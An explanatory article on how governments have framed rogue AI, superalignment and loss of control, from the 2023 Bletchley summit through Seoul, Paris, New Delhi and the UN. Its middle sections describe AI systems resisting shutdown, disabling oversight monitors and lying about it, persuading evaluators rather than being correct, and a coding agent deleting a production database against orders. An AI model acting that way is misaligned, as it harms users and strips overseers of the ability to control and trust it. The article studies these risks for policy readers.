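# Rogue AI and superalignment as a risk category in government discussions

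## What do governments mean by rogue AI and superalignment?

Rogue AI is an informal name for an artificial intelligence system that acts against, or beyond, what its developers and users intended. Governments have discussed it as a separate risk since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, sorted the summit's discussions into four risk categories: misuse of AI, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities in the most advanced models; "rogue AI" and superalignment; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Frank describes rogue AI as a highly advanced system that makes decisions its developers did not foresee or intend, so unlike misuse, it does not require a person who means harm.

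Official texts mostly use the term "loss of control" instead of "rogue AI" or "superalignment". The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, groups individual risks under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The government noted that the paper was not a statement of policy, but the term has lasted and is also a section heading in the International AI Safety Report, the expert assessment that countries at the summit commissioned.

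Most accounts of loss of control rely on the idea of alignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned with a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. The choice of party matters because a developer, a user and the wider public may want different things. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allows for all of these parties. It also describes how misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for their goal, or the system may draw the wrong general lesson from good training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it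 and went to the old spot.

Alignment and control are different. Uuk and colleagues argue that a system that fully shares its developers' aims stays controllable, but that developers may also keep a misaligned system under control with enough safety measures. So for developers to lose control, both the system's alignment and the safeguards around it have to fail.

Frank quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses "existential risk" to mean a threat of human extinction, the lasting disempowerment of humanity, or a collapse of civilisation too severe to recover from. Writers disagree on whether loss of control requires a superintelligence. Some link the two, while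 the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

### Superalignment

The word superalignment comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which announced a research team of that name in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team's two leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that nobody yet knew how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent.

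Their reasoning starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers already use to train chatbots. People judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Once a model works on problems that its supervisors cannot check, their approval no longer shows that its answers are right, so Leike and Sutskever concluded that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The problem can also arise before superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct.

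OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it work on aligning more capable systems, rather than align a superintelligence directly. That first researcher would also have to be aligned, and the plan for this had three parts. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems' work, an approach known as scalable oversight, while the team studied how models apply human guidance to tasks that nobody supervises. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, the team would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had already secured and gave itself four years. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the deadline at mid-2027.

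The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's funding commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* but could not see how the approach made the hard parts of the problem easier. The team had little time to test the approach, because OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, the same month both its leaders left the company.

Governments still discuss the problem of superalignment but mostly no longer use the word. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 describes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models. The team funds research into ways of rewarding desired behaviour. A key difficulty is finding methods that need little or no human oversight, so that they still work at scale. This is very close to the problem OpenAI set itself in 2023.

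### Two routes to losing control

The UK's discussion paper distinguishes two ways people could lose control of AI. They might gradually hand over important decisions to AI and find they cannot take them back, or AI systems might act to increase their own influence and reduce that of humans. The International AI Safety Report later called these passive and active loss of control.

The passive route requires neither ill will from people nor an unusual goal in the machine. Organisations delegate decisions to software because it is cheaper than a person or at least as good, and competitors follow. Users tend to overrate the reliability of the output (automation bias), and some decisions become too fast or too opaque for anyone to review properly. As more of the economy depends on such systems, putting people back in charge becomes harder. The UK paper compares the result to climate change because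 many people may see it happening and still find it difficult to stop.

Bengio and colleagues report a clinical study in which doctors, after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis, were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without the software. This loss is small, and retraining might well reverse it. But a hospital that switched the system off would have to rely on doctors who were less skilled than before they used it, and that choice could get harder with each year of use.

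The active route requires more of the technology because, according to the UK paper, a system must have both the disposition to reduce human control and the capability to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition could come from a person's instructions or from an unintended goal. The argument for the second possibility, which researchers call instrumental convergence, is that a system will usually get further with whatever it is trying to achieve if it keeps running, gathers resources and avoids interference. A system could therefore resist being switched off without valuing its own survival, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task.

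As for capability, the UK paper discusses AI systems that could manipulate people, break into computer systems, and survive and copy themselves online without help. Bengio and colleagues add a third condition, the setting in which people deploy the system. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

An office agent might be told to clear a backlog of invoices while a monitor halts it whenever it opens confidential files. If the agent disables the monitor to finish the job and then denies having done so, it has taken a small step along the active route. Bengio and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the laboratory, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted.

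The UK paper treats the two routes as connected, because a system that already controls a good deal has less to do to gain control of the rest. The second Safety Report separates them, covering only the active kind in its section on loss of control and some of the passive kind in a chapter on human autonomy. A minister who read the 2023 paper may therefore use "loss of control" for a much broader set of risks than an official who read the 2026 report.

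### How much control has to go?

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control scenarios as ones in which general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They deliberately keep the definition narrow, distinguishing these scenarios from the many current cases in which AI behaves in ways nobody wanted.

The wording has become more precise over time. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left open whether a case would count as loss of control if recovery was possible but very expensive. The 2026 text does count such cases. Charlotte Stix was by then a member of the report's writing group.

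Stix and colleagues apply the first edition's definition to a real incident, in which a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. The user had clearly failed to direct the system, but people easily regained control, so the case falls outside the Safety Report's definition. They think the incident would fit the looser wording in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

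*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's definition, with its high bar, because catastrophic cases call for a different kind of response, and a different urgency, from other failures. But the definition is little help to anyone deciding how to handle a smaller incident. One AI policy practitioner, interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss-of-control events from public information, called the concept "poorly defined to date". In the ordinary sense of "control", a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically caused a loss of control.

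Stix and colleagues would settle the matter with degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then split the range into three bands:

- *Deviation* covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily, with losses below about $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US national risk assessment.
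- *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers permanent events of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

The bands are meant to reflect both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. The scheme therefore ranks scenarios by cost and is little help in assessing a low-cost failure that nobody can stop. It still lets officials discuss the wiped database and the end of humanity without treating them as the same kind of event.

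A deeper objection is that these definitions describe loss of control without defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must take some effort, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise. On this account, a person or group in control must be able to set and revise goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and its parts must work toward roughly the same ends. Damage to any of these can mean some loss of control.

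Humans can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court could receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that it can no longer tell what is true. The judges would be unable to do what they set out to do, even though no machine had taken over the court and every system involved may be doing exactly what its user asked. Chin and colleagues think that such losses have existed for a long time and require nothing close to superintelligence.

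This describes the passive route better than the Safety Report's definition does, because it focuses on what people can no longer do rather than on what a machine has escaped. But it is a very wide category for governments to use. Chin and colleagues' examples include an airline chatbot that granted discounts against company policy and software that wrongly flagged Dutch benefits applicants for fraud. They ask readers to specify who has lost control in each case and at what level, which distinguishes an airline losing control from humanity losing control but doesn't tell a government which cases belong in a programme on rogue AI.

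### Where the category runs into others

The line between rogue AI and other AI harms is also unclear in the official papers. In its chapter on societal harms, the UK's discussion paper says that discrimination caused by a biased model is "a kind of alignment problem", since the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Its chapter on loss of control says that organisations already use misaligned systems that cause harm, such as recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients. By that standard, misalignment is an ordinary defect of software in daily use. The rogue AI category adds the claim that some future system could act on its misalignment in ways people cannot correct.

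The line between loss of control and misuse is also unclear. A person can instruct a system to evade control, and both the UK paper and Bengio and colleagues count this as one form of the active route. Possible motives include terrorism and a belief that advanced AI is humanity's natural successor. Bengio and colleagues add that people who grow attached to an AI system may want to free it from its restrictions. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park instead separates "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control". Under the declaration, a terrorist ordering a system to preserve itself by any means would count as misuse, but the UK paper discusses the same act under loss of control.

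## How did rogue AI become a separate category at the 2023 summit?

Researchers worried about losing control of AI long before governments held summits about it. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023) traces the concern back to at least 1972. The concern reached ministers in 2023, after ChatGPT had let the public try the technology. In March an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI experts. It said that the world should give priority to preventing human extinction from AI, as it should for dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

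A British government white paper had promised "pro-innovation" regulation that would not stifle investment, while the prime minister and his senior colleagues kept raising AI safety with other countries. Janjeva and colleagues attributed this apparent split in policy to a lack of clarity about how to classify the risks. They wrote for two research centres, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. Their August 2023 briefing offered the government a classification in time for the summit.

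They sorted risks by the stage in an AI system's life at which they arise: design and training, deployment, or long-term spread through society. Misalignment falls under design and training, where it shares an entry with dangerous capabilities and is listed alongside data privacy, security flaws and environmental harms. They illustrate it with an imaginary medical AI that looks for drugs to prevent cancer and picks ones that also kill healthy cells. They place other risks that the summit would discuss as loss of control at later stages. They class a system that nobody can adequately monitor or control in operation as a deployment accident, and the weakening of human judgement through routine delegation as a long-term effect.

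Janjeva and colleagues did this deliberately. Public attention had moved towards "existential risks", but they thought it was often more useful to classify risks by stage. They reasoned that a policy works best at the point where a risk begins, so a minister can use a scheme built on stages to see where to step in. The scheme also considers harms that people already suffer alongside harms that may never happen. Its drawback is that it has no single entry for a system that people cannot stop, although it allows for failures at one stage to worsen those at the next. A minister who wanted to discuss that possibility would have had to combine material from three parts of the scheme.

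### How the UK drew the scope

The UK government made loss of control one of the summit's two focus areas, separate from misuse. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental and whether they affect one person or the whole world. But it limits the summit to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, called misuse and loss of control the two biggest potential risks for the global community.

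The introduction describes the second area, loss of control, only as risks that could come from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It gives no examples of loss of control, although it lists biological attacks, cyberattacks and interference with critical systems as examples of misuse.

The summit did not focus on misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation. Officials wrote that they did not mean to minimise these risks, but that they were best dealt with through each country's own policies and existing international processes, such as those at the OECD, the Council of Europe, the Global Partnership on AI and the G7's Hiroshima process. The UK wanted to avoid duplicating existing work, and thought the novel risks of the most advanced models still needed an international conversation.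 Loss of control therefore became a separate category partly because other forums were already dealing with other risks. This was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting for about 100 people, but it meant that a risk could get its own heading without anyone first showing that it was more likely or more serious than the risks left to others.

The guest list may have mattered too. In the debrief for CSIS, Frank counted nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, among them China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. He also noted that the summit's discussion of cybersecurity covered only attackers who do not work for a state, although many specialists in Washington worry most about China. He thought a quarrel between rivals would have been out of place after the UK had made such an effort to invite China. Loss of control suits such a meeting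 because governments can discuss it without accusing one another. The guest list's influence is an inference, since the UK's stated reason for treating loss of control separately was the novelty of the risk.

The number of categories grew as the summit approached. The discussion paper had three, because it covered societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control. The first day then had four roundtables on risks:

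- misuse of frontier AI, chaired by François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister;
- unpredictable advances in what frontier AI can do, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- loss of control over frontier AI, chaired by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for communications and information;
- the integration of frontier AI into society, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University.

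The societal roundtable restored some of the topics that the introduction had left to other forums. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* still described misuse and loss of control as the focus, and said the summit would "also include" discussions of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

These four roundtables correspond to the four risk categories in Frank's debrief, though he renamed the third. Teo's session was titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI", and its published summary contains neither "rogue AI" nor "superalignment". The category was the UK government's, but Frank seems to have taken both terms from OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, which he quotes on the difficulty of stopping a superintelligent AI from "going rogue".

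The second and third roundtables covered closely related topics. Yi Zeng's group discussed abilities that developers did not foresee, while Teo's group discussed unforeseen actions. For example, a model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking falls under the topic of Yi Zeng's group, but if it starts hacking without being asked, it falls under that of Teo's group.

### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, introduced the subject to the public at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he listed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, then terrorism, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and finally loss of control. He said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI sometimes called superintelligence. He then quoted the one-sentence statement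 on extinction.

He qualified this heavily, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk "right now", that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious if the risk did materialise, however unlikely that was, and because many of the biggest developers of the technology were themselves warning of it.

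The second part is weaker than it sounds. A day earlier, the Government Office for Science had published *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), for which officials consulted more than 50 experts. The paper noted that many of the people who expected artificial general intelligence soon, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, had a commercial interest in it. Companies need investors and users to believe their models are powerful, and the officials thought this was highly likely to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. They were discussing forecasts of capability, but the same concern could apply to warnings of disaster, because a warning that a product might escape human control is also a claim about how powerful it is.

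Sunak's proposals were modest next to the danger he described. The UK would not rush to regulate, because he did not see how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, it would set up an institute to test models, which became AISI, and propose a global expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries at the summit took up the panel idea within days by backing a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. This became the International AI Safety Report.

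News outlets reported Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech differently, though each drew on a real passage. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with him saying that the risk of extinction should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sunak was quoting that statement, clearly with approval, but LBC presented it as his own words. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* opened with him saying that AI risks were serious but nothing to lose sleep over. He had given that reassurance about loss of control, but Computer Weekly applied it to AI risks in general.

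### One clause in the declaration

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries said that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said this was partly because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes the risks hard to predict. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not.

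The declaration refers to "issues of control", a much looser phrase than "loss of control", which it does not use. It also does not use the words "existential", "extinction" or "superintelligence". "Issues of control" could cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction as well as a system that nobody can shut down. A government could therefore agree to the text without taking a view on whether the second is possible. The signatories singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology for special concern, and people usually worry about misuse in those domains.

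Even so, the clause gave the category more standing than a British discussion paper could, because governments with very different views of AI had now agreed that problems of control were distinct from deliberate misuse. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities, in particular to prevent "misuse and issues of control". The declaration commits the signatories to identifying risks together, building a shared scientific understanding of them and developing their own policies, but it requires no specific measures and allows national approaches to differ.

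A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that the declaration did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The commenter still rated the wording slightly above expectations, "maybe B+", and thought the number and importance of the signatories were very good by comparison. The milder wording may well have helped to attract those signatories, because it would have been harder for so many governments to sign a more explicit statement.

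### What Roundtable 3 concluded

*AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's record of the first day, summarizes each roundtable. Its half-page summary on loss of control is the fullest account of what participants said about the subject. Officials discussed the points with each session's chair, and the UK released them as host, not as government policy. The summaries do not attribute points to countries or people, so nobody outside the room can tell whether a point had general support or came from one speaker.

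The first of six points in the summary of Teo's session is that the AI systems of 2023 were "relatively easily controlled" because they needed a human to prompt them, generally failed when they had to plan towards a goal over time, and had little ability to act in the real world. The UK government's discussion paper similarly described AI agents that got stuck in loops and could not correct their own mistakes. But the summary also predicted, under the same point, that future models would probably improve in all these respects, with significant consequences.

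The next warning is that even an AI that appears highly intelligent may not make the decisions a human would, and that without adequate supervision, a future system might consider actions its developers would not anticipate or intend. Frank's description of rogue AI follows this wording closely.

The third point contains three judgements about existential risk. Current models do not pose such a risk. It is unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that substantially evade human control. There is also "currently insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled.

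That last sentence is almost identical to one in the Government Office for Science's paper from a week earlier, so whoever drafted the summary probably took it from there. In that paper, the Office immediately added that many experts considered such a threat highly unlikely, and that to pose one, a system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The roundtable summary omits the experts' doubts and these conditions, and includes only a statement that AI researchers are actively discussing the question.

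The fourth and most surprising point is that it "may be suitable" to take more substantive action in the near term, which could include greater restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development or "potentially even a pause" in them. People could still enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety. Seven months after the open letter, its central demand appeared in a document published by a government, though in very cautious terms and only for "some aspects" of development.

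The fifth point is about the difficulty of enforcing a pause. Such measures might need new incentives, and their success would depend on compliance, and so on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from getting round them. This is as much an objection to a pause as advice on how to run one, because if careful developers stop and reckless ones carry on, the most advanced systems may end up with the people least concerned about controlling them.

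Finally, the summary lists steps that people could take immediately. Society should not hand some decisions to an AI system, so it needs to work out how to avoid relying on AI too much. Developers and governments should test models rigorously in secure environments, and researchers should study how loss of control could happen. Overreliance relates to the passive route and secure testing mostly to the active one, so the participants were treating both as one subject, as the discussion paper did.

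The idea of a pause did not get much further. In its overall summary of the summit, the UK government listed eight more ambitious policies for later meetings to take up, and a pause is not among them. The nearest is a suggestion that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe to deploy. Another participant suggested that any AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Both suggestions would restrict the use of finished models, whereas a pause would restrict the development of new ones.

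### How one summary supported opposite readings

Frank's debrief for CSIS gives a much calmer account of the session. He writes that the delegates "resolved to define" which decisions people should not hand to an AI system. He also reports that they regarded current systems as "relatively easily controlled" and as posing no existential risk, after a year in which "AI doomsayers" had been prominent in public debate.

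The phrases Frank quotes are genuine, but in the original, the sentence about existential risk goes on to note uncertainty about whether uncontrollable systems are possible, and the next sentence says that nobody can rule out a threat from future AI. Frank leaves both points out of his account of the delegates' conclusions, and he does not mention a pause. The summary also doesn't record a resolution to define anything. It says that there are decisions AI should not make and that society needs to think about overreliance.

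The debrief still presents rogue AI as a risk under serious debate. Frank explains why future models might develop goals at odds with human instructions, and he reports OpenAI's admission that nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. In his section on societal risks, he adds that the summit's organisers accepted rogue AI might never materialise. But the debrief omits that the summary left the worst case open and raised the possibility of stopping some development because of it.

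Journalists had already read the key sentence the other way when it appeared in the Government Office for Science's paper. City A.M.'s *No10* opened by reporting that the government could not rule out an "existential threat" to humanity, and only later gave the experts' view that this was highly unlikely. The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, also opened by reporting that there was insufficient evidence to rule out the threat, but immediately added that many experts thought the risk had "very low likelihood and few plausible routes".

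The summary could be read in opposite ways partly because it makes separate claims about systems in 2023, systems that do not exist yet, and what governments might do. These claims are compatible, so a writer can quote any one of them accurately and still give readers the wrong impression of the whole. Frank's selection answers whether AI was about to escape control in November 2023, but not the question set for Teo's session, which was whether and how very advanced AI could lead to a loss of control in the future.

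The phrase "insufficient evidence to rule out" also causes trouble because it gives no probability. Someone could accept it whether they put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million or one in two. Whether it justifies restrictions depends on who has the burden of proof. A failure to rule out catastrophe is a reason to hold back if developers must first show that their systems are safe, but not if those who fear a catastrophe must first show that it is likely. Participants in another session, on the role of scientists, said that the burden should stay with the companies selling AI. Sunak in practice put it on those who wanted new rules, by declining to legislate for something he did not yet understand. The summary of Roundtable 3 does not endorse either position, so it can list a pause as an option without recommending one.

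### "Existential" in the next roundtable

The summary of Roundtable 4, on AI in society, uses "existential" in a different sense. According to the UK government's record, the frontier AI that people already know about seriously endangers society and is "an existential threat to democracy", equality, fairness, and human and civil rights. According to the same page, current models "do not present an existential risk".

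Both statements can be true. Teo's group was discussing a threat to humanity from systems that escape control, while Schaake's group was discussing a threat to institutions and rights from systems that may work as designed. A permanent end to democracy could count as an existential risk even in the stricter sense if it did drastic and lasting damage to humanity's future, but the summary of Roundtable 4 does not claim that the damage would be permanent. It seems to use "existential" more to say that these risks deserve priority. If the word marks the risks that deserve a summit, then applying it to discrimination and disinformation challenges the UK's choice of focus. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, also challenged that choice in a speech in London that day.

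The UK government did not repeat the word in its overall summary. It reported "suggestions" that societal risks might themselves pose an "urgent threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. It said participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability, the subjects of the other three roundtables, as "particularly pressing" harms. It also acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and that many wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as risks at the frontier.

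## What happened to the category at later summits?

Later hosts dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the series as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the AI Seoul Summit and the AI Action Summit in Paris. India then called its summit the AI Impact Summit. Governments described loss of control most explicitly in Seoul, after "safety" had gone from the title, but left it out of the texts they agreed in Paris and New Delhi. In September 2026 it was the subject of a UN Security Council session.

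### Seoul: systems that evade oversight

The UK and the Republic of Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the statement lists examples: a system might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy itself and adapt to new surroundings without explicit human permission.

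The phrase "capability or propensity" matches the UK discussion paper's two conditions for the active route to loss of control, but the paragraph does not cover the passive route. The category therefore became narrower as its wording became more precise, as also happened later in the second International AI Safety Report.

Evasion was also prominent in the statement. Safety came first of three themes, ahead of innovation and inclusivity, and evasion was one of only two severe risks that the ministers described in any detail. The other was that a model might help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. The ministers cited existing treaties and a Security Council resolution on weapons, but no existing law on evasion, and noted that governments needed more empirical data on highly autonomous models. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment"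 of such models, with safeguards such as the capacity for meaningful human oversight.

The ministers also planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. For example, governments might agree that a model that can copy itself to a new server and keep running there needs extra safeguards before release. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had never before agreed to develop shared thresholds. But the ministers stated only an "ambition" to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

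### What the companies promised

A day before the ministers met, the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies had made voluntary promises. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

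Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and explain how the company planned to keep risks below them. The company would monitor how close its models came to those thresholds, and would continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged the remaining risk low enough. If no safeguard could reduce the risk enough, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

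That last promise goes further than anything the ministers accepted for themselves. Participants in the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control had raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. The Seoul promise is a conditional version of that idea. It applies to one company's model at a time, and the company decides when to invoke it.

The commitments do not mention loss of control, misalignment or human oversight. They refer to "severe risks" and leave each company to decide which risks those are, with input from its home government "as appropriate". The companies agreed to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", a phrase that poorly describes a system acting on its own initiative. A developer could therefore meet the commitments by setting thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks but none for evading control. It could also include one for evading control, and the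 ministers' statement the next day gave it a reason to.

There were also doubts about whether the companies would keep voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) reported that four developers had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test models before release. According to a Politico report from April 2024, three of them had not yet given AISI the promised access. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously" need accompanying regulation.

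### Paris: safety as past business

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The joint statement, "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (AI Action Summit, 2025), lists six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. The signatories launched a platform for public-interest AI, welcomed an observatory of AI's energy use, and noted that energy had not been a topic at earlier summits.

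The statement from the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit treats safety mostly as past work. One short paragraph on "Trust and Safety" commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks that the signatories undertook to keep addressing were those "to information integrity", which means disinformation and similar problems. The statement does not mention AI evading oversight, misalignment or loss of control.

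The Paris statement also does not mention two items carried over from Seoul. The first is thresholds, on which the ministers had wanted proposals ready for this summit. The second is the final version of the expert report on AI safety, which the ministers had looked forward to. It came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit, and included a section on loss of control.

According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries signed the text, along with the European Union and the African Union, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Both countries had changed government since the Seoul summit. The House of Lords Library records that the new British government did not sign, without giving a reason, and describes the text as mainly about risks related to inclusivity and sustainability.

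The UK and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, but a year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about safety. By then, at least, neglect of safety was not enough to stop either from signing, even though the UK had built the first summit around misuse and loss of control. The two texts differ more on governance. The Paris signatories supported new UN bodies and wanted more coordination of international rules, whereas the New Delhi declaration stresses national sovereignty and voluntary measures. That difference fits the objections to global governance that American officials voiced in 2026. It explains the British refusal less well, because by 2026 British ministers were asking for a single set of global standards. These are inferences from the texts, and either government may have changed its mind between the two summits.

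### New Delhi: "security aspects"

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, noted that it was the first in the Global South. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the principle "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and arranges its themes under seven headings:

1. Democratizing AI Resources
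2. Economic Growth and Social Good
3. Secure and Trusted AI
4. Science
5. Access for Social Empowerment
6. Human Capital
7. Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency

The declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "control". The closest passage is under the third heading, where the signatories say that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They do not explain what those aspects are. The phrase could include an AI system that escapes its developer, but it could as easily mean protecting AI systems from hackers. The signatories also recognise industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". The one new project under this heading is the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practice that any country can adapt.

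Negotiators had settled this wording before the leaders arrived. A draft dated 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), contains the same security passage as the final text, so nobody cut a sentence on loss of control from it in the last days of bargaining. The draft is labelled "revised", however, and an earlier version might have included more on the subject.

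The Indian embassy's copy of the declaration lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia and the UK, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a total of 91. The declaration has more endorsements than any earlier summit text, but it has the least material on systems escaping control.

### The United Nations takes up the subject

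While the summits moved to other topics, the UN was building two permanent bodies, an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments would discuss rules. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their support for both. According to UN News (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres wanted them to connect science with policy, reduce fragmentation and let every country take part. The last aim was a real change, because the summits had invited governments selectively.

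Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* reported that the panel would have 40 members and two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and that the Dialogue would meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a London research institute, called the arrangement "a symbolic triumph" but expected the new bodies to be "mostly powerless". She also doubted that the UN could keep pace with the technology.

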